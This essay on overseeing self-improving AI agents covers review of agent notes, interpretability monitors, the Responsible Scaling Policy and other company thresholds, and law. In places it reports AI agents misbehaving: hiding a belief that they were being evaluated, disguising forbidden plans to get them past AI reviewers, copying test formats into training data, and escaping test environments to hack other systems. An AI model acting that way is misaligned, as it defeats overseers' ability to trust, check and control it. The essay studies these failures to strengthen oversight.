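Fresh questions, as in the SGM, make it harder for an agent to learn the test itself, but they don't help if all the questions miss the same flaw. An agent is less likely to pass several different tests by accident. A test that the developer never uses to choose updates can show whether the gains are general.

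An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that during a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An agent that behaves better under evaluation could pass the comparisons with both its predecessor and the original while its behaviour at work got worse. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real jobs, but they also need to monitor the agent's work itself.

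People can't read every note. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies of an agent wrote 200,000 notes a day. A person reading one note a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so reading them all would take more than 400 people. If one note in a thousand is harmful, four people reading a random 1% would find about two of the day's 200 harmful notes. Over time, they could estimate how common harmful notes are, but nearly all of those notes would remain in place.

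Automated reviewers can read every note, but people then have to check the ones they flag. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful notes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag 190 harmful notes and about 2,000 harmless ones, and miss ten harmful notes. Five people could check the flagged notes, more than 90% of which would be false alarms. Raising the threshold for flagging would save them time but let more harmful notes through.

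The best recent example of automated review is an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) required each agent to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, and the description could not be changed afterwards. One AI reviewer checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. Approval covered only the exact code reviewed, so any edit needed a new review.

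After the runs, a further check of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, which the SGM's budget guards against. In others, the agent copied the test's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

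The figure of 39 includes only the cheating that the check caught. The reviewers also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so they may have overlooked some of the same problems. Planting known violations and counting how many the reviewers find would give a better estimate of what they miss.

Companies could report on this kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions.

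### Reading a model's internal activity

Most reviewers look at what an agent writes and does. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this evidence may become less informative because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

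Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. At each step, the model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate these into text with two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of a list, and the other tries to reconstruct the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original list.

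This is how the team found Claude's unspoken belief that it was being evaluated. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents given these descriptions did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data.

But nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or readable. A fluent description could be partly wrong, so the team checked its main findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same December 2026 update describes the interpretability team's shift in focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

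The value of such a monitor probably depends on what the self-modifying agent changes. If the agent only writes notes, the model stays the same and the monitor should still work. If the agent retrains its weights, the numbers the monitor reads may come to mean something else. The developer would then have to test the monitor again after each round of training, and perhaps retrain it.

### Training a failure away

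When the fault is in the weights and no clean saved version exists, the developer has to train the bad behaviour out. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to do this. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results.

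Each failure had between three and five tests. On each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops sharply when progress on any one test is small. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

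The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the longer conversations the researchers used as a final check.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, which together covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

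In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the released version's 72%. The training used only about 2,400 examples, but the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

These results make it more plausible that automated repair could keep up with automated change, at least for failures that people can measure. The agents work by improving a score, so they can't fix a problem that nobody has thought to test for. Some failures may also appear only after days of work, which would allow the agents far fewer attempts at a fix than half-hour training runs do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that safety research could therefore fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to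 get.

They also didn't test whether the repairs survive further training on other tasks, which a self-modifying agent would undergo. A direct test would be to have a repaired model practise coding by Absolute Zero's method and repeat the safety tests every ten steps, as Shao and colleagues did with unrepaired models.

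## Who watches for self-improvement, and what happens when a limit is reached?

Tests and repairs help only if someone is required to carry them out and act on the results. The companies that build AI models set the most specific limits on AI self-improvement, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached one. These limits concern AI's role in building its successors.

### Three companies' limits

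Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much AI help, and twice as fast as its best stretch without such help over at least three generations of models. A doubling that Anthropic expects counts as well as one it observes.
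- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough to double the pace.

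OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

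Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, at version 3.1 since April 2026, also has two levels for AI research. In the September 2025 wording, a model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

| | Evidence | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
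| Anthropic | Trends in benchmark scores, staff surveys, estimates of AI's effect on research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Work towards published safety goals, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
| OpenAI | Automated tests and closer expert study | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | At High, stronger security. At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
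| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment of the model | A company governance body | Tighter security, and an approved argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled could exceed Anthropic's limit and still be less than halfway to OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's lower level would depend on what "substantially" means.

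According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's safety case, an argument that a model is safe, needs approval before the model's general release. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This matters because a model can help build its successor without being released.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require a pause at the threshold in most circumstances. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, to test its models' alignment systematically, and to research unusually strong security. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it won't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped,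 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development if it clearly leads the field and can't yet make that case.

Critics of the other two frameworks object to companies judging themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the governance section thin and too dependent on internal judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety documentation with no outside evaluator. It adds that OpenAI never defined the safeguards that would satisfy the Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end its own halt by setting the standard for those safeguards itself.

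OpenAI has already had to apply a Critical threshold, but for hacking rather than self-improvement. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a dispute in July over a model that had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system.

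OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a newer model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both carried the Critical rating. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the month before. Its framework allows the company to release a model that has reached Critical, the highest limit, if OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

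### The August report and the figure of 1.97

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about evidence in February 2026. An Anthropic risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with this conclusion but did not accept the argument for it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The report had also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which was more important for what came later.

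METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

In a February note on the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. In April it clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, because readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous.

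Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models in use on July 15, rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in the February report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less sure of its judgement than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now scored so high that the tests could no longer show how much better a new model was.

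That left the pace of progress as the main evidence. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private report also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

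Anthropic's best estimate, 1.97, is below 2, but the company can't rule out a true figure of 2 or more. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, but lowering it to 1.8 would still leave a chance of about 25%. The policy doesn't specify how sure the company must be of the doubling, and it uses "plausible" only for the cause.

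The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR's ratio of 1.9 used the average pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year. But the policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained stretch, and Anthropic may have been progressing slowly just before the change. If its fastest earlier stretch had run at 17 points a year, the ratio would be 1.7.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold measures how fast capabilities are growing, while the risk from a given model depends on what it can do and how well the company controls it. An early warning is also useful mainly if it comes before the danger is high.

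Cotra went further, judging from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In that assessment, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled by October. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing, in the same week as METR's review, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would have had a modest immediate effect. Outside review becomes compulsory if a report covers models past the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Below the threshold, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section anyway as part of its larger assessment.

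The review appeared 113 days after the date the report described. If the pace of progress had doubled, as much progress would have happened in that time as in more than seven months at the old pace. The policy asks for compulsory reviews within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

### Outsiders on the inside

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 took place under several different arrangements, and the later ones mostly gave it more access.

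| Arrangement | What the evaluators could use | What the company could do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and ten working days with the model | Edit the text |
| METR's review of the August report's misalignment section, October | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact the review |
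| METR's assessment of research speed, November | Scores of unreleased models, training data and about 15 interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redact non-public information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Access much like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

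For the Mythos 5.1 check, METR (2026) worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review but did not block or redact any of it. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

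Anthropic described the newer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Their assessments could fill the gap in outside checks on self-improvement, but only if OpenAI has agreed with at least one of them to include that subject.

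Anthropic selects its formal reviewers, with the Trust's approval, which limits the comparison with bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish, because their powers come from law. Anthropic's policy does bar formal reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and it says they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

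Even a well-placed evaluator can convince outsiders only with evidence it is allowed to share. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of research speed. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that this left outsiders less able to verify the findings. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protected commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research.

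That is a serious argument, since publishing a method for speeding up research could speed up everyone's research. But it doesn't justify hiding the details from a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### Proposals to pause or set a ceiling

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* called for a way to pause frontier AI development and for others to be able to verify the pause. Anthropic wrote that if the world could effectively slow development to gain time, "we think that would likely be a good thing." Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* summarises the argument as keeping open the option to slow or pause.

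No company or country will hold back for long if it suspects that its rivals are still going. This is why Anthropic doesn't promise to stop alone, and why verification matters. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it at publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

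The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* welcomes Anthropic's warning but objects that the company understates both the danger and the barriers to control. Self-modifying agents add one such barrier because they can be hard to detect. Inspectors watching data centres could look for a large training run by its chips and electricity use, but they would have little chance of noticing the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run, which cost about $22,000.

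On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a ceiling on AI ability instead of a pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring the limit by perplexity, which was chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's idea.

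Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.04, for example, gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

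Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it gives one number for any model, changes smoothly, and doesn't saturate as soon as a model learns to pass a particular exam. But labs would have to agree on which text to use and what units to count in. If one lab's tokens are half as long as another's, a perplexity of 2 for the first lab represents the same skill as a perplexity of 4 for the second.

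In his reply for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity doesn't measure. A lab at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power to train the model to solve problems, which would make it more capable without crossing the limit.

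The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, shows the weakness even more clearly. It raised its score from 20% to 50% without changing the model's weights, so the model's perplexity stayed the same. A perplexity ceiling could slow the growth of the underlying models, but it would need to be paired with a separate measure of what agents built on them can do.

### What the law requires

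The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for this purpose, has tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. The Code does tell developers assessing those risks to consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research.

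The Code requires developers to update a model's safety report after release if they have reason to think the old justification no longer holds, for instance after more training or new tools, but it relies on them to notice. The Act is more specific about "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes its developer described in advance. The developer must also guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. The Act's duties for high-risk systems may not apply yet, because the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them from August 2026, in most cases to December 2027.

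The Act is weak on models used only inside a company. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model that only helps to train its successor falls outside the law. The Commission may soon test how far these exemptions reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

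California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That could make a voluntary limit binding, but the companies distinguish their voluntary commitments from legal requirements. Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements to separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) describes some practices in its *Preparedness Framework* as going beyond the law.

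### Who watches the small changes?

Nearly all of these rules take effect when a company has a new or much more capable model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must analyse a model sooner if it is significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agent that writes 20 notes a day would add 1,800 to 3,600 notes between reports, and none would count as a new model. OpenAI's framework also covers significant new features, so giving an agent a memory might call for a review, but what the agent later writes in that memory would not.

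Agents inside the companies get more attention. Anthropic's August report describes automated monitoring of its staff's agents, blocks on some actions, and code reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot project in which outsiders assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This kind of monitoring would catch a drifting agent if it did something suspicious, but wouldn't necessarily show that 600 ordinary notes had made the agent less likely to refuse a harmful request.

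Responsibility is less clear when a customer is running the agent. The developer tested the model but may never see the notes on the customer's machine, while the customer can read the notes but can't rerun the release test because it has no copy. Under the EU Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, but the Act has no rule for deciding who made the modification when the agent did it during a routine job.

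Gradual harm could also stay below the level at which regulators step in. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If 10,000 copies of an agent each picked up a bad habit and caused $200,000 of damage in separate incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion limit.
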